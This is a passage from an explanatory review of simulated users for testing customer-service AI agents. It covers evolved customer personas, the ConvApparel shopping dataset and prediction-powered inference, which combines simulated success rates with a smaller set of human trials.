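*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) does this without retraining the simulator, by searching for better instructions and using recorded conversations to judge them. The recordings come from Zhou and colleagues' study, with 222 retail and 90 airline conversations for training, and another 120 retail and 60 airline conversations held back for testing. The training conversations would take people about 50 hours at the nine or ten minutes per task that Seshadri and colleagues expected.

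The search improves a short computer program that writes *personas*, descriptions of how a customer communicates:

1. For each task, the program asks a language model for up to ten different customers with the same goal. At the start they vary in how terse, sceptical, frustrated and vague they are.
2. The simulator plays each customer in a conversation with the agent.
3. A second program reduces each conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the customer pushes back. These are much the same measures as in the User-Sim Index.
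4. The personas get a score for *human-likeness*, the probability that a classifier gives to the customer being a real person, and one for *coverage*, the extent to which they span the range of real customers.
5. A language model reads the best and worst conversations and suggests what to change. Another edits the program, and the cycle repeats up to 70 times.

Coverage keeps the search from settling on a single convincing character. It is calculated as

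1 − (a + b) / 2d

with a minimum of zero. Here a is the average distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one, b is the average distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one, and d is the average distance between two real conversations. Ten copies of one believable angry customer would have a small b but a large a, because most real customers would have no simulated customer near them.

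The programs ended up with practical instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the opening message or answering only one question at a time. With one simulator on the held-out retail tasks, the average of the four behavioural scores rose from 35.1 to 76.5, compared with 87.8 for people. The search had optimised nearly the same measures, so a separate test with human judges is more convincing. In that test, which used 16 judges and 87 conversations, the judges took the evolved customers for people in 80.4% of cases, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator. None of these figures measure whether an agent succeeds as often with the evolved customers as with people.

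The researchers also fine-tuned two copies of an agent on successful simulated conversations. One copy learned only from conversations with the standard simulator, and the other from a mixture that included evolved customers. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the copy trained on the mixture succeeded 36.4% of the time and the other 29.5%. The reported 23% improvement is relative; the difference is about 7 percentage points, or only 1.1 times its standard error if the chats were split evenly. The difference in unwanted actions is stronger evidence, at about 1.9 times its standard error. They occurred in 10.2% of chats with the copy trained on the mixture and 18.6% with the other. The participants had cards on screen suggesting what to say next, so they were not behaving entirely naturally.

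### ConvApparel and the unhelpful shopping assistant

Developers also need simulators to predict how people would treat an agent unlike the one in the recordings. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset, built at Google, to test whether simulators can do this. It contains 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot. In about a fifth of the tasks, participants unknowingly used a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords and focused on trivial details. After each task, participants reread the conversation and marked where they had felt satisfied or frustrated.

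Meshi and colleagues compared three simulators. One followed written instructions, one was also given the three most similar real conversations before each message, and one was fine-tuned on the dataset. In the main test, the two simulators that used human data were given only conversations with the good assistant, then tested with the bad one. Their simulated shoppers became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as real shoppers had. The shoppers simulated from written instructions alone stayed unnaturally patient.

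Human data therefore taught the simulators something about how people react, beyond what they typically write. But the test covered only one kind of bad assistant, and the simulated conversations were still easy to recognise. A trained classifier spotted nearly all of them, and even a simple method that counted words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in Google's summary of the project, mention flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking as giveaways. The project did not train an agent, and they say that nobody yet knows how realistic a simulator has to be to train a good one.

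### Correcting a simulated success rate

A simulator used only to measure an agent does not have to be realistic if a small human sample is used to measure the simulator's error. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. Running several simulators can't replace the human sample, because they may all be wrong in the same direction. *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, treats disagreement between simulators as a sign that an estimate needs checking against human data, and says any correction must be checked the same way.

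A standard way to combine the two kinds of result comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It adds the average difference between human and simulated results on a small paired sample to the average from a large simulation:

estimate = F + (H − S)

F is the simulated success rate over a large set of N tasks. H and S are the human and simulated success rates on n other tasks, drawn at random from the same pool.

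Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated tasks. On 100 tasks run with both the simulator and people, it succeeds 78% of the time with the simulator and 62% with people. The simulator overstates the success rate by 16 points on these tasks, so the corrected estimate of the agent's success rate with people is 80 − 16 = 64%.

The same sum can be written as 62 + (80 − 78). The 62 comes from people, and the simulation adds two points because the 100 paired tasks were slightly harder for it than the rest. So the simulation only corrects for luck in which tasks people got. The confidence interval is valid however bad the simulator is, but a bad simulator makes it wide.

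### When the correction saves human trials

The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

σ²(simulated) / N + σ²(human − simulated) / n

where σ² is the variance from one task to the next. With the human results alone, it would be σ²(human) / n. Simulation is cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The correction then saves human trials if the difference between the paired results varies less than the human results do.

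With pass-or-fail results, this depends on how often the simulated and human customers get different results on the same task. In the example, the number of tasks where only the simulated customer succeeds is 16 higher than the number where only the human does. The split could be 18 to 2, or 23 to 7. If the results were unrelated, it would be about 30 to 14. The human results have a variance of 0.62 · 0.38 = 0.236, so 100 human trials alone give a standard error of 4.9 points. With a split of 18 to 2, the paired differences have a variance of 0.20 − 0.16² = 0.174, and the standard error falls to 4.3 points. With 23 to 7, it rises to 5.3 points, so using the simulation makes the estimate less precise.

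Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this by giving the simulation a weight λ, chosen from the data:

estimate = H + λ·(F − S)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the simulation. The table shows how many human trials it would take without simulation to match the precision of the 100 paired trials.

| Disagreements in 100 pairs | Original method | Best weight |
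|---|---|---|
| 20 | 129 | 147 (λ = 0.65) |
| 30 | 83 | 112 (λ = 0.37) |
| About 43 (unrelated) | 57 | 100 (λ = 0) |

With the best weight on the simulated results and a very large simulation, the number of human trials needed falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated results. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the trials by a quarter, and one of 0.7 cuts them by about half. Simulated scores that are always 16 points too high do no harm, because the correction removes a constant error. The reduction depends on whether the tasks that are hard with simulated users are also hard with real ones. Running each task several times in simulation and averaging the results can raise the correlation by removing some of the simulator's randomness.

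In results from Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded with US participants in 31% of attempts at tasks where it always failed with the simulator, and in only 39% at tasks where it succeeded with the simulator three times out of five. If the relationship between simulated and real success were that weak at every level of difficulty, simulation would save hardly any human trials.

The paired sample also has to represent the people the agent will serve. In that study, a correction measured with speakers of Standard American English would have overestimated success with speakers of African American Vernacular English by about 11 points. Developers need to set aside some conversations for the correction, because a simulator will look more accurate on the conversations it was tuned on than on new ones. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) wastes less data by training several predictors,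 each on a different part of the human sample, and correcting each one with the part it was not trained on.

Finally, each agent needs its own correction. A simulator that doesn't account for rudeness would inflate a rude agent's score more than a polite one's, so subtracting the same 16 points from both could leave them in the wrong order. People need about 16 hours per agent to complete 100 paired tasks, at nine or ten minutes per conversation.
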